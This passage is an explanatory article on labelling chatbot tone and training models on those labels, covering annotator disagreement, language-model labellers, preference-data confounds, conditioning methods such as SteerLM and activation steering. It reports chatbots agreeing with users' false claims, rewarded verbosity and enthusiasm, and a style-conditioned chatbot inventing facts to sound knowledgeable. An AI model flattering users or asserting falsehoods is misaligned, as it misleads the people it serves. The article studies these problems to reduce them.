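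Readers from different cultures may also hear tone differently. "Relocate the dough" could sound efficient in one country and rude in another. Much of the research on disagreement doesn't test this directly. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) list cultural background as a cause of disagreement but didn't compare annotators from different cultures. They also cite a warning that demographic groups don't account for all the differences between individuals. A developer with users in several countries needs several annotators from each, because with only one, the developer can't tell national habits from personal taste.

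*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) recommends handling disagreement between annotators according to how subjective the task is. Labels like "repetitive" and "agrees with the user's claim" usually have a right answer, so a third annotator or a discussion can settle the dispute, and the developer can add the decision to the codebook. For a more subjective label like "friendly", the developer should correct clear misreadings of the codebook and otherwise keep every annotator's label. If three of five annotators find a reply friendly, it can go into the training data with a score of 0.6 instead of a yes.

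A majority vote would turn that 0.6 into the same "yes" as a unanimous verdict. Öhman and colleagues point out that even an average loses information. A friendliness score of 2 out of 4 could mean that everyone found the reply mildly friendly, or that half found it cold and half found it gushing. Keeping only replies with unanimous labels is also risky, because the replies that everyone calls friendly are probably the most effusive, and a chatbot trained on them might gush.

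### Language models as annotators

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so a developer may have people label a sample and then use a language model, or a small classifier trained on the human labels, to label the rest. The developer has to instruct and test the language model, as with human labellers, but instructions written for people may not work well for it.

Finch and colleagues found this when they asked ChatGPT-3.5 to label the 1,634 replies mentioned above. The model misinterpreted parts of the instructions written for human labellers, and the accompanying examples made its labels worse. When they gave it a whole conversation to label, it often skipped replies. They settled on a prompt containing the conversation so far, one reply, one question and a definition, with an instruction to explain its reasoning before answering yes or no. They also turned off the randomness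 in the model's output, which made its labels more accurate.

The model still did poorly on repetition. It agreed with the human annotators on 88.6% of replies, but a program that always answered "no" would have agreed on about 92%, so a high accuracy figure can be misleading when a label is rare. The model's most common errors across all the labels included failing to use earlier parts of the conversation. Newer models should do better.

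By 2025, models were much better at judging empathy. Kumar and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a prompt with a few worked examples, and its median kappa with the experts was 0.60, slightly above the 0.58 between pairs of experts. The comparison favours the model a little, because they compared its ratings with the median of three experts' ratings, which is steadier than any single expert's. The experts had also had little or no training on the questions, so 0.58 is a low standard for comparison. Despite its median of 0.60, the model's kappa was only 0.17 on whether a reply dismissed the person's emotions, so it would be a poor choice for removing dismissive replies from a training set.

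*Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro* (2025) also favours models over crowdworkers. Three assessors compared the model's and the crowdworkers' empathy scores for 20 essays without knowing which was which, and a majority preferred the model's score for 18 of them. This is weak evidence because the assessors were co-authors of the paper and the essays were the ones on which the two scores differed most.

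Models seem to do best when the wording makes the emotion obvious. Inoshita and colleagues asked four models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, to label 2,000 GoEmotions comments, and sampled 40 answers per comment from each model. They correlated the share of a model's answers that named an emotion with the share of people who chose it. The correlations were 0.59 to 0.76 for gratitude, which people often express with "thanks", but only 0.10 to 0.15 for approval. Three of the four models greatly overused "disapproval". The models were small, were given no examples, and labelled the writer's emotion, so the figures may not apply to tone labels from a larger model.

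The same experiment suggests that a developer can't replace a panel of people by running one model many times. The models' answers varied only slightly more on comments that divided people, with correlations of 0.20 to 0.24. A much smaller model trained on the dataset's human labels reached 0.47. Agreement between several language models isn't a safe substitute for human checks either, because the models may share mistakes.

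To validate a model, a developer should compare its labels with people's on replies that weren't used to write the prompt. The developer should calculate kappa and positive agreement for each label, and the same figures for pairs of human annotators. Overall scores can mislead, especially if the developer converts a rating scale to yes or no. Kumar and colleagues compared crowdworkers with an expert on one question, whether a reply would make someone feel accepted, and got F1 scores from 45 to 94.7 out of 100, depending on where they put the cutoff.

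The test set should also include replies that separate friendliness from traits that usually accompany it, such as agreement. The warm correction and the curt "Yes, yeast needs sugar" in the codebook are examples. Such replies may be rare in ordinary data, so a model that labels agreement as friendliness could still get a decent kappa on a random sample.

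## Finding out what labelled data rewards before training on it

Once the labels are reliable, a developer should find out how else the labelled replies differ from the others. For example, any other property that is more common in replies marked friendly than in the rest is a possible confound.

### Simple counts

The easiest check is to count how often two labels occur together. Suppose a developer has 1,000 replies to users who have said something false.

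| | Friendly | Not friendly |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the false claim | 300 | 100 |
| Doesn't agree | 200 | 400 |

Of the friendly replies in this collection, 60% agree with the false claim, compared with 20% of the others. The problem is in the replies, and the annotators may have followed the codebook perfectly, so training them further wouldn't help.

The developer should make the same comparison for length, formatting (such as lists, bold text and emoji), topic and factual correctness. If the friendly replies are mostly about baking and the unfriendly ones mostly about tax, a model may learn to be friendly only about baking. The developer should also check who or what wrote the replies, because if a single language model wrote most of the friendly ones, all of that model's habits will correlate with the label.

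Listing the words that are unusually common in the friendly replies takes a few minutes and can reveal confounds that nobody thought to look for. In Meta's data, a list like this for messages with hearts would probably have included "bye". But word counts won't show that replies are overconfident or flattering. Finding that out requires reading the replies, and a language model usually does this when there are thousands of them.

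### Comparing traits with people's choices

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) presents a toolkit for finding out which traits preference data rewards. The data consists of pairs of replies and people's choices between them. For each pair, a language model picks the reply that shows a given trait more, or answers that both or neither do. It repeats this for 40 traits, including "has a friendlier tone" and "agrees more with the user". The toolkit then compares the language model's picks with the people's choices.

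The comparison produces two numbers for each trait. The first, relevance, is the share of pairs in which the language model picked one reply over the other. The second is Cohen's kappa between those picks and people's choices. The trait's strength is the product of the two.

Suppose there are 1,000 pairs, and the language model finds a difference in friendliness in 400 of them. Relevance is 0.4. People chose the friendlier reply in 240 of the 400, or 60%. The language model sees the two replies in random order, so chance agreement is 50%, and

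$$\kappa = \frac{0.6 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 0.2 \qquad \text{strength} = 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.08$$

The same number comes from subtracting the friendlier reply's losses from its wins and dividing by the total number of pairs: (240 − 160) / 1,000 = 0.08. Strength ranges from −1 to 1, and a negative value means people tended to choose the reply with less of the trait.

Fixing chance at 50% can make a large difference. In MultiPref, one of the datasets that Findeis and colleagues examined, 77% of choices went to the reply stored second. The usual formula for kappa estimates chance from those proportions, which would have shrunk the strength of "is more concise" from −0.29 to −0.06.

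The researchers applied the toolkit to three datasets. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare replies from two chatbots and vote for the better one. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs, each judged by two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo. PRISM consists of conversations about values and controversial topics. The table shows the strength of some of the traits. Its MultiPref figures use only the human judgements.

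| The preferred reply tends to | Chatbot Arena | MultiPref | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| be more verbose | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| have more structured formatting | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| be more factually correct | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| be more polite | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| have a friendlier tone | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| agree more with the user | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Verbosity has a higher strength than friendliness in all three datasets. A developer who trained on the Chatbot Arena votes hoping for a friendlier chatbot would probably get a wordier one with more bullet points.

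The low strength figures for agreeing with the user don't rule out a problem, because strength is low whenever a trait is rare. The language model found a difference in agreement in only 11% of the Chatbot Arena pairs. In those pairs, kappa was 0.31, which means that people chose the more agreeable reply nearly two-thirds of the time. When the replies differed on "agrees with user even if factually incorrect", people also chose the one that did so nearly two-thirds of the time, while MultiPref's annotators chose it only about a third of the time. For a rare but serious fault, a developer should look at kappa and the number of pairs it is based on, as well as strength.

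The strength of a trait also varies with the kind of judge. In MultiPref, the strength of verbosity was 0.30 to 0.32 for experts, 0.37 for non-experts and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. Formatting and formal language followed the same order. Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts, and GPT-4 Turbo even more so, may rely on simpler rules of thumb. GPT-4 Turbo and the language model that labels the traits may also respond to the same features. In either case, replacing expert judges with a language model may strengthen a preference for length.

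The toolkit's results depend on the language model that labels the traits. Two of the researchers labelled 101 pairs for ten traits, which didn't include friendliness. When they and Gemini 2.5 Flash both saw a difference, they agreed on its direction 88% of the time on average, but only 64% of the time for factual correctness. Language models can also disagree with each other. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated replies by Gemini 2.5 Pro as more polite than GPT-4o's, with a strength of 0.47, while Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the same replies as less polite, with a strength of −0.22. Their scores for friendliness were much closer (0.48 and 0.35). If a finding about tone will affect what goes into training, the developer should check it with a second model from another company and read some of the pairs.

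### From preferences to labels

The toolkit can also compare the traits of two models. When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, an experimental version was competing on Chatbot Arena. Findeis and colleagues took the experimental version's published replies, had the released version answer the same prompts, and labelled the experimental version's reply as "chosen" in every pair. The strength was 0.97 for verbosity and 0.95 for an enthusiastic tone, so the experimental version was more enthusiastic in at least 95% of pairs. It also used far more bold text and personal pronouns.

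A developer can do the same with affective labels by pairing a friendly reply with an unfriendly one to the same message and treating the friendly one as chosen. A high strength for "agrees more with the user" would then suggest that training on the friendly label could also reward agreement. Pairing replies to the same message removes topic as a confound.

Strength shows that a trait goes with people's choices, but not that it caused them. If the friendlier reply was also the longer one in 300 of the 400 pairs in the worked example, people may have been choosing replies for their length.

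| | Pairs | People chose the friendlier reply |
|---|---|---|
| Friendlier reply is longer | 300 | 210 (70%) |
| Friendlier reply is shorter | 100 | 30 (30%) |

In both rows, people chose the longer reply 70% of the time. Friendliness made no difference to their choices, but its strength is still 0.08. Real traits are often correlated too. On Chatbot Arena, the replies that the language model rated as more correct also tended to be longer, more structured and more confident. A correlation can matter even if it isn't causal, because a model trained on these choices may still become friendlier.

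### Finding traits that nobody listed

A fixed list of traits can't reveal a habit that its designers didn't anticipate. Two other methods propose traits from the data.

The first method builds on constitutional AI, in which a language model judges replies by a written list of principles, called a constitution. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) instead infer the principles from people's choices between replies. For each of many pairs of replies, they show a language model which one people chose and ask it for principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". They group similar principles and keep one from each group. The language model then applies each remaining principle to all the pairs. The researchers discard principles that predict more choices incorrectly than correctly or that apply to less than 10% of the pairs,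 and the best of the rest form the constitution.

A language model could propose principles that match its own preferences instead of those in the data. To test for this, the researchers reversed every choice in AlpacaEval, a set of human judgements about chatbot replies. GPT-4o's own judgements matched only 27% of the reversed choices. With a constitution derived from 65 pairs, its judgements matched 66% of the choices in 65 new pairs, so the constitution had captured some preferences in the data that ran against the model's own.

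Some of the constitutions for the original AlpacaEval choices included a preference for verbose or redundant replies. The researchers doubt that annotators consciously followed such a rule, but a developer who wants a less repetitive chatbot would need to know about the preference. But quite different constitutions can explain the same choices equally well, so developers would still need to read the pairs to check a principle.

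The second method, from *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026), compares replies using embeddings instead of asking a language model to guess why people chose one. An embedding is a long list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. The researchers subtract one reply's embedding from the other's, then train a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to reconstruct each difference from a few building blocks called features. They used 32 features per dataset, with about four active for any one pair.

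At first, a feature is only a number with no name. The researchers show a language model five pairs in which the feature is especially strong and ask what distinguishes the replies. A language model then applies that description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if the answers match its values well enough. Finally, they estimate how each feature relates to people's choices:

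$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta z + \gamma \ell)$$

Here $z$ is how much more reply A shows the feature than reply B, $\ell$ is the difference in their word counts, and $\sigma$ converts the total into a probability. The coefficient $\beta$ measures how strongly the feature predicts the choice between replies of equal length. In the example above, where people simply preferred longer replies, $\beta$ for friendliness would be close to zero.

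The features seem to capture real reasons for annotators' choices. In one dataset, annotators had explained some of their choices in writing, and the method never used these explanations. A language model matched 60% of them to at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33% for the same number of inactive features. Movva and colleagues also report that their method found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as Inverse Constitutional AI.

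The researchers found that preferences about tone often conflict between datasets. Informal tone and flippant jokes both helped a reply on Reddit and Chatbot Arena, but informal tone hurt it in PRISM and flippant jokes hurt it in HH-RLHF, an older Anthropic dataset. Feedback Forensics found the same split over casual language, with a kappa of 0.20 on Chatbot Arena and −0.30 on PRISM. Developers often combine such datasets, and the conflicting preferences may cancel out or affect the chatbot unpredictably.

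Even a strong effect needs interpretation. In a dataset called Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered a reply's chance of being preferred by 34 percentage points. Most of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to the topic probably doesn't explain the drop. Movva and colleagues read the replies and concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to what the users had asked. A reward model trained on the data could still learn to penalise the topic where it is relevant. A model could likewise learn to penalise expressions of sympathy if most of its training examples were answers to routine factual questions.

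### Adjusting votes for tone

A developer may want to know which replies people would prefer if tone played no part. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and Li (2025) tried to work this out for votes on Chatbot Arena. They used a language model to classify the chatbot's tone in each conversation on a five-point scale from "very negative" to "very positive", and they counted emoji. They then fitted a logistic regression to separate the effect of each chatbot's underlying quality from the effects of tone, emoji, length and formatting. This extended an adjustment in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), which covered only length and formatting. The earlier adjustment had moved GPT-4o-mini below most of the leading models on the leaderboard and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

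With tone included, Grok-3 and the experimental Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the rankings, and Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive replies beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. Very negative replies also beat neutral ones, but only 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them.

These figures suggest that tone has a larger effect than Feedback Forensics found for friendliness, which had a strength near zero. But the measures differ, because the top category of the sentiment scale means extremely enthusiastic, while Feedback Forensics counts even slight differences in friendliness. The Feedback Forensics figure for enthusiasm on Chatbot Arena implies that people chose the more enthusiastic reply about 58% of the time when the replies differed in enthusiasm.

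Chen and colleagues caution that positive replies may also be better answers, in which case the adjustment would remove some real quality along with the tone. An adjustment based on their scale may also confuse tone with disagreement, which is a problem for anyone concerned about sycophancy. They define "positive" as friendly and supportive, and "negative" as slightly dismissive or mildly critical. A warm correction of the baker's theory about sugar is both friendly and mildly critical, so a classifier could put it in either category.

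### What to do about a confound

The remedy depends on whether the confound is a fault. Agreeing with a false claim is always a fault, so the developer in the first example could discard all 400 replies that do it, leaving 200 friendly replies and 400 unfriendly ones, none of which endorses an error. Length isn't a fault, so the developer should instead rebalance the data by choosing friendly and unfriendly replies with a similar range of lengths. Rebalancing for several properties at once quickly uses up the data, and the developer may have to collect more replies of the rare kinds, such as friendly corrections.

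Relabelling keeps the examples but changes which reply is marked as better. Movva and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena voters strongly disliked refusals, even when the other reply contained harmful content. The researchers swapped the chosen and rejected replies in the 1,000 pairs where this pattern was strongest, then trained a reward model on the relabelled data. The swaps raised accuracy on a safety test from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no measurable loss on other tests. Guessing would score 25% on the safety test.

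Swapping the choice makes sense there because voters were asked which reply is better, and a developer could reasonably overrule their answer. But if a friendly reply endorses the baker's theory, changing its affective label to "not friendly" would make the label false and could teach the model the wrong meaning of friendliness. Developers should change a tone label only if it breaks the codebook's rules, as when an annotator has marked "Great question!" as friendly.

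The most direct remedy is to write pairs of replies that differ only in tone. Movva and colleagues point out that preference data can measure only properties that vary within a pair. If both replies correct the user, choosing the friendlier one can't reward agreeing with the user. For the baker, the friendly reply might be, "You're in good company worrying about the sugar, but sourdough rises without any. I'd check how cold your kitchen is." The other might be, "The lack of sugar is a common suspect here, but sourdough rises without any. Check how cold the kitchen is." Both are 20 words long, correct the same mistake and give the same advice.

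Even these two replies differ in more than friendliness, since the first uses more personal pronouns. That may be hard to avoid and probably does little harm. A bigger risk is that a language model writing thousands of such pairs may put the same stock phrase in every friendly version. The developer should rerun the word counts and trait comparisons on the new pairs, and vary the wording until no single phrase identifies the friendly version.

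## Training a model to produce a labelled tone on request

In conditioning, each training example shows the model a label along with the user's message. An example for the baker might look like this.

| Part of the example | Text | Does the model learn to write it? |
|---|---|---|
| Message | My loaves are flat because there's no sugar in them. Yeast can't work without it. | No |
| Label | friendly: yes; repetitive: no; agrees with the claim: no | No |
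| Reply | You're in good company worrying about the sugar, but sourdough rises without any. I'd check how cold your kitchen is. | Yes |

Training adjusts the model to reduce a number called the loss. For one example, the loss is

$$L = -\log p(\text{reply} \mid \text{message}, \text{label}) = -\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, z, y_{<t})$$

where $x$ is the message, $z$ is the label, and $y_t$ is the reply's token at position $t$. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning uses the same formula without $z$.

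The model learns to use the label because it helps predict the reply, even though the formula has no separate term for following the label. Suppose half the training replies to the baker open warmly and half open flatly. Without a label, the best the model can do is give each opening a probability of 50%, for a loss of 0.69 on that choice. With an accurate label, it can give the right opening a probability of nearly 100%, and the loss falls almost to zero. After training, the developer or user sets the label, and the model writes the kind of reply that went with it in the training data.

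### Early tests on small talk

Researchers were already conditioning chatbots when the models were far smaller. In *What makes a good conversation?* (2019), See, Roller and colleagues used automatically computed labels to control a small network that chatted with strangers. For question-asking, they checked each training reply for a question mark, sorted the replies into 11 groups containing 0%, 10% and so on up to 100% questions, and used the group number as the label. The chatbot asked a question in 1.4% of its replies at the lowest setting and 97.7% at the highest. For specificity, they scored how rare the words in each reply were and divided the scores into ten levels.

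They also tried conditioning on repetition, but it didn't work because the training data had too few repetitive examples. The data came from conversations between people, in which about 5% of the pairs of adjacent words had appeared in the same speaker's earlier turns, compared with 47% for the chatbot. Nearly every training reply would have been labelled "not repetitive", so the network could learn almost nothing from the label. Adding some of the chatbot's own repetitive replies to the training data, labelled as repetitive, would probably help.

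See and colleagues instead reduced repetition while the chatbot was writing, by lowering the probability of any word that would repeat an earlier pair of words. They then had crowdworkers chat with 28 versions of the chatbot for six turns each and rate the conversations. More than 100 people rated each version. The table shows some of the average ratings, adjusted for differences between raters. Avoiding repetition was rated out of 3 and the other qualities out of 4.

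| Version | Avoids repetition | Engaging | Interesting | Seems human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | 2.08 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 1.71 |
| Repetition penalty | 2.86 | 2.82 | 2.84 | 2.40 |
| Penalty, conditioned to ask more questions | 2.81 | 2.99 | 2.92 | 2.35 |
| Penalty, conditioned to be more specific | 2.81 | 2.91 | 2.81 | 2.45 |
| Another person | 2.79 | 3.04 | 2.92 | 3.35 |

Most of the improvement came from the repetition penalty. Conditioning on questions or specificity added at most 0.17 to the engagingness rating, and each rating has a margin of about 0.1.

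The controls also interfered with one another. Raising specificity from its lowest setting to its highest cut the share of replies with questions from 49% to 8.5%, probably because questions in small talk tend to use common words. With the question control at its highest setting, the repetition penalty lowered that share to 80%, because it made the chatbot less likely to reuse word pairs such as "do you" and "what is".

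### Labelling one dataset with another

A program needs examples to recognise a sympathetic tone. *Controlling Style in Generated Dialogue* used examples from Image-Chat, which covers 217 styles by the researchers' count. But a chatbot trained on those conversations kept mentioning photos that the user couldn't see, so the researchers used Image-Chat to train a style classifier and ran it on four collections of text-only conversations, about 190,000 in all. Of the labels it assigned, 51% were for positive styles, 20% neutral and 29% negative. The researchers then added each label to the end of the preceding conversation and fine-tuned a chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters on the result.

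On Image-Chat itself, the classifier picked the assigned style only 13.0% of the time, though this is far above the 0.5% expected from guessing. Because so many of the styles overlap, a wrong answer may still be close to the right one. Across whole datasets, its labels were plausible. "Knowledgeable" was the most common style in conversations based on Wikipedia articles, and "sympathetic" was the most common among people responding to someone else's emotional story.

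The researchers tested the chatbot by requesting a style and labelling the reply with a classifier trained on Image-Chat. The classifier detected the requested style in 23–32% of replies when the requests followed the mix of styles in the training data, and in 11–19% when the researchers requested every style equally often. The chatbot was therefore less reliable at producing styles that were rare in training. These figures may overstate its accuracy, because it learned from a classifier's labels and may have picked up the classifier's mistakes.

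As a more independent check, crowdworkers chatted with the chatbot and then picked which of five styles it had used. They were right 41% of the time for a version trained with a label on every example, and 35% for one trained with labels on three-quarters of them. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Requesting a style slightly lowered the second version's rating for seeming human, from 4.10 to 3.77 out of 5.

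In some sample replies, the labels changed the content as well as the tone. When a user mentioned listening to Bach, the "knowledgeable" reply was "Bach is a great composer. He was born in Bavaria, Germany." Bach was born in Eisenach, in Thuringia. The chatbot had learned to sound knowledgeable by making factual claims, whether or not they were true. When another user mentioned being an English major, the "scholarly" reply was about psychology.

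### SteerLM and HelpSteer

*SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proposed conditioning as an alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which builds in values that users can't adjust later. *HelpSteer* simplified the method and provided a new set of labels for it.

HelpSteer's predictor scores replies from 0 to 4 on nine attributes. About 200 annotators rated 37,120 replies on five of them, and labels for the other four (quality, humour, creativity and toxicity) came from OpenAssistant Conversations. The predictor then scored the OpenAssistant replies, so every reply had a full set of scores, including for attributes that OpenAssistant's volunteers had never rated. HelpSteer fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on these replies and their scores. The original method also had the model write new replies for further training, but HelpSteer dropped this step because it helped very little.

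| HelpSteer attribute | A high score means that the reply | Correlation with helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | is useful overall | 1 |
| Correctness | is accurate and covers everything requested | 0.85 |
| Coherence | is clear and consistent, and doesn't repeat itself | 0.63 |
| Verbosity | is long and detailed | 0.26 |
| Complexity | uses sophisticated language | 0.24 |

None of the five attributes measures friendliness. Coherence covers repetition, clarity and consistency together, so a developer could ask this model for a more coherent reply but couldn't ask it only to avoid repetition.

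Some settings worked better than others. Turning up verbosity raised the average reply length from 422 to 1,125 characters. Turning up complexity raised the reading level only from US school grade 8.5 to 9.1.

The labels improved the replies overall. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions with answers graded by GPT-4, the model trained with labels scored 7.54 out of 10, while the same base model fine-tuned on the same replies without labels scored 6.29. But the labelled model's answers were twice as long, and a language model acting as judge may favour length. Volunteers who didn't know which model had written which answer preferred the labelled model to Llama 2 Chat 57.5% of the time, a smaller lead.

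SteerLM's training doesn't check whether the model's replies match the requested values, so a model asked for verbosity 1 could write a reply that the predictor would score 3. *HelpSteer2* describes a correction called SteerLM 2.0. The original model writes several replies to each request, and further training shifts the new model towards the ones that best fit the requested values.

Results with SteerLM also depend on how developers implement it. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and a very high value often means garbled writing. HelpSteer's model had the lowest perplexity of the six models its developers compared. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) reports a very high perplexity for its own version of SteerLM, which used different training data and a different procedure from the original.

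### Why one setting changes another

A perfectly trained conditioned model would follow Bayes' rule:

$$p(\text{reply} \mid \text{message}, \text{friendly}) \propto p(\text{reply} \mid \text{message}) \times p(\text{friendly} \mid \text{message}, \text{reply})$$

The first factor on the right is how often the reply occurs in the training data, whatever its label. The second is the probability that an annotator would label it friendly. The model therefore reproduces friendly replies in the proportions in which they occurred, including everything else they had in common.

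In the previous section's example of 1,000 replies to false claims, 300 of the 500 friendly replies agreed with the claim. If the developer trains on all 1,000 with only the friendliness label, a model that fits the data perfectly will agree with 60% of such claims when asked to be friendly, but only 20% when asked to be unfriendly.

The developer can work around this by adding the agreement label to the input. They can then request "friendly: yes; agrees with the claim: no", a combination found in 200 of the replies. Unlike filtering, this method keeps the 300 friendly replies that agree. It requires a reliable agreement label, and someone has to remember to set it.

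The method is weaker when the data contains few examples of a combination of labels. If only five friendly replies had corrected the user, the model would have to combine what it had learned about each label separately. It might write an unfriendly correction or a friendly reply that agrees with the user, depending on which label had the stronger effect. Some combinations, such as a very brief reply that covers every detail, are hard to satisfy however many examples there are.

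HelpSteer tested the effect of leaving out some of the labels. Without the correctness label, the model's MT-Bench score fell from 7.54 to 6.92, but the reading level of its replies rose from 8.7 to 9.0. HelpSteer warns that a model could learn to write replies that sound sophisticated but have little basis in fact. Leaving out the helpfulness label slightly improved the model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models avoid common misconceptions. This suggests that asking for helpfulness, as annotators had judged it, made the model slightly less accurate.

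### Wrong labels and missing labels

A conditioned model also learns the annotators' errors. Suppose the friendly and flat openings are still equally common, but 20% of the labels are wrong. Only 80% of the replies labelled "friendly" then open warmly, so a model that matches the data will open flatly in a fifth of its replies to requests for friendliness. The label also helps prediction less, reducing the average loss on the choice of opening from 0.69 to 0.50 instead of almost to zero.

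Errors have a different effect on a rare fault. Suppose 60 of 1,000 replies are repetitive, and an annotator catches 48 of them but also wrongly marks 47 of the others. About half the replies labelled "repetitive" are then fine, but only 12 of the 905 labelled "not repetitive" are actually repetitive. That is 1.3%, compared with 6% of the whole collection. Since a developer would normally request "repetitive: no", a fairly inaccurate label could still be useful if the collection contains enough repetitive replies for the model to learn the difference.

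A user may also send a message with no label, and a model trained only on labelled examples has no practice with such input. *Controlling Style in Generated Dialogue* tested a version of its chatbot trained with labels on only 75% of the examples. When no style was requested, this version's replies had a perplexity of 3.76, compared with 4.03 for the version trained with labels on every example and 3.63 for one trained without labels. Leaving out some labels therefore made replies more natural when no style was requested, though the chatbot followed requested styles a little less often.

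The model's default tone will then resemble the mix of tones in the examples whose labels were left out. If the developer leaves out labels at random, this mix includes the unfriendly and toxic examples. It is safer to leave labels out only for replies whose tone would make a good default.

Another option is to guess a suitable label from the user's message, but a poor guess may be worse than no label. The researchers measured how well their chatbot predicted real replies in a test set, using perplexity, where lower is better. The version trained with 75% of the labels scored 10.15 without a label, 9.49 with a label inferred from the reply itself, and 11.14 with a label guessed from the previous message alone. A modern language model reading the whole conversation would probably guess better.

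### Asking in ordinary words

Most people who want a chatbot to change its tone now just tell it to. A developer can do this in a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation. An instruction such as "be friendly, but don't repeat yourself" works much like a row of labels, but the developer doesn't have to choose the set of possible labels before training.

In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of a small model, Pythia-2.8B, on the same conversations, one with plain-language instructions in the prompts and the other with SteerLM-style lists of features and levels. Plain language had the stronger effect on the replies. The requests were for concepts to include in a reply, so the result may not carry over to tone.

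The researchers' own model fell between the two. They had given it labels from the start of pretraining, through a separate channel that the conversation couldn't overwrite. It followed requests more reliably than either fine-tuned model when other text in the prompt was written to undo them. However, they estimate that labelling enough text to avoid repeating any during training would take about half as much computing as the pretraining.

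In December 2025, ChatGPT users could request a tone by choosing one of seven preset base styles, which TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new personality settings let you pick the vibe* lists as Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient, Nerdy and Cynical. Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* describes further controls, including warmth, enthusiasm and emoji, that users can set to more, less or default. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT gets tone controls*, these controls probably work as an extension of custom instructions, the standing requests that users write themselves.

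ChatGPT's personality settings don't affect everything it writes equally. OpenAI says that a user who selects Friendly and asks for Python code will get code without the conversational style. A saved memory that the user prefers serious replies, or an instruction during the conversation, can override the chosen personality. A trained style can also spread beyond its setting, as when training for the Nerdy personality encouraged mentions of goblins that also appeared outside that personality.

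OpenAI says the settings affect only tone and style, not capabilities. This may not be true of developers' own system prompts, since a request for warmth may also make a model agree more. "More warmth" is vaguer than a score of 3 on a scale with written definitions. Developers still need people to label the replies to find out whether the setting works.

### Steering tones inside the network

A developer can also change a model's tone by altering its activations, the numbers that the network computes as it processes each token. This is called activation steering. The developer collects pairs of texts with and without a tone, such as empathy, and averages the difference between their activations. The result is a direction, $v$, that represents the tone. While the model writes, the developer adds some multiple of that direction to its activations, $h$. For several tones at once, the simplest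 method is to add them all:

$$h' = h + \sum_k \alpha_k v_k$$

Here $\alpha_k$ sets the strength of tone $k$. However, the directions overlap. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) measured the overlap in a small Llama model using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity was 0.46 for "casual" and "empathetic", so adding one direction partly adds the other. It was −0.45 for "concise" and "expert", so those two partly cancel out.

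ORBIT, the researchers' proposed method, rotates activations instead of adding up separate directions. It first finds the part of the activations that covers all the requested tones. At each new token, if the activations point away from any of those tones, ORBIT rotates that part towards a combined target without changing its size or the rest of the activations. An optional extra push helps when a tone is barely present.

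The researchers tested every combination of up to three tones from a set of five: expert, empathetic, cautious, casual and concise. GPT-4o mini scored each reply from 0 to 10 for each requested tone. The table shows the average scores before and after steering with ORBIT.

| Tones requested at once | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.80 → 6.11 | 4.10 → 7.03 | 3.86 → 6.14 |
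| Two | 5.06 → 5.94 | 5.07 → 6.44 | 4.98 → 6.09 |
| Three | 5.22 → 5.79 | 5.21 → 5.59 | 5.16 → 5.65 |

The gain shrank from 2.3–2.9 points for one tone to 0.4–0.6 for three. With three tones, adding the directions gave slightly higher average scores than ORBIT on two of the models, but it tended to strengthen some tones to the detriment of others. ORBIT's gains were more balanced. Steering also made the replies a little less coherent, and with three tones coherence fell from about 91 out of 100 to between 84 and 88.

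The main comparison leaves out asking for the tones in a prompt, which a developer would normally try first. Castillo and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, AxBench, in which simple prompting worked better than adding directions to a model's activations.

ORBIT leaves the model's weights unchanged, but it still depends on labelled examples. If the empathetic texts also agree with the user more often, the direction for empathy will include some agreement. Ghasemi and colleagues treat empathy and sycophancy as separate traits in a second set of tests. Their method can suppress one trait while strengthening another, so a developer could try to increase empathy while reducing sycophancy, although the researchers have tested this kind of suppression only in a limited setting.

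## Rewarding or filtering replies by their labels

Someone has to choose a conditioned chatbot's tone. A developer who always wants friendly replies may prefer to make friendliness the default, by training only on friendly examples or by rewarding friendly replies.

Filtering is the simpler method. The developer fine-tunes the model only on replies labelled friendly, leaving out any labelled repetitive. A model that fits this data perfectly will write the same replies as a conditioned model set to "friendly: yes; repetitive: no", with the same confounds. In the earlier example, 60% of the friendly replies agreed with a false claim, compared with 40% of all replies, so filtering for friendliness alone would make the training data more sycophantic.

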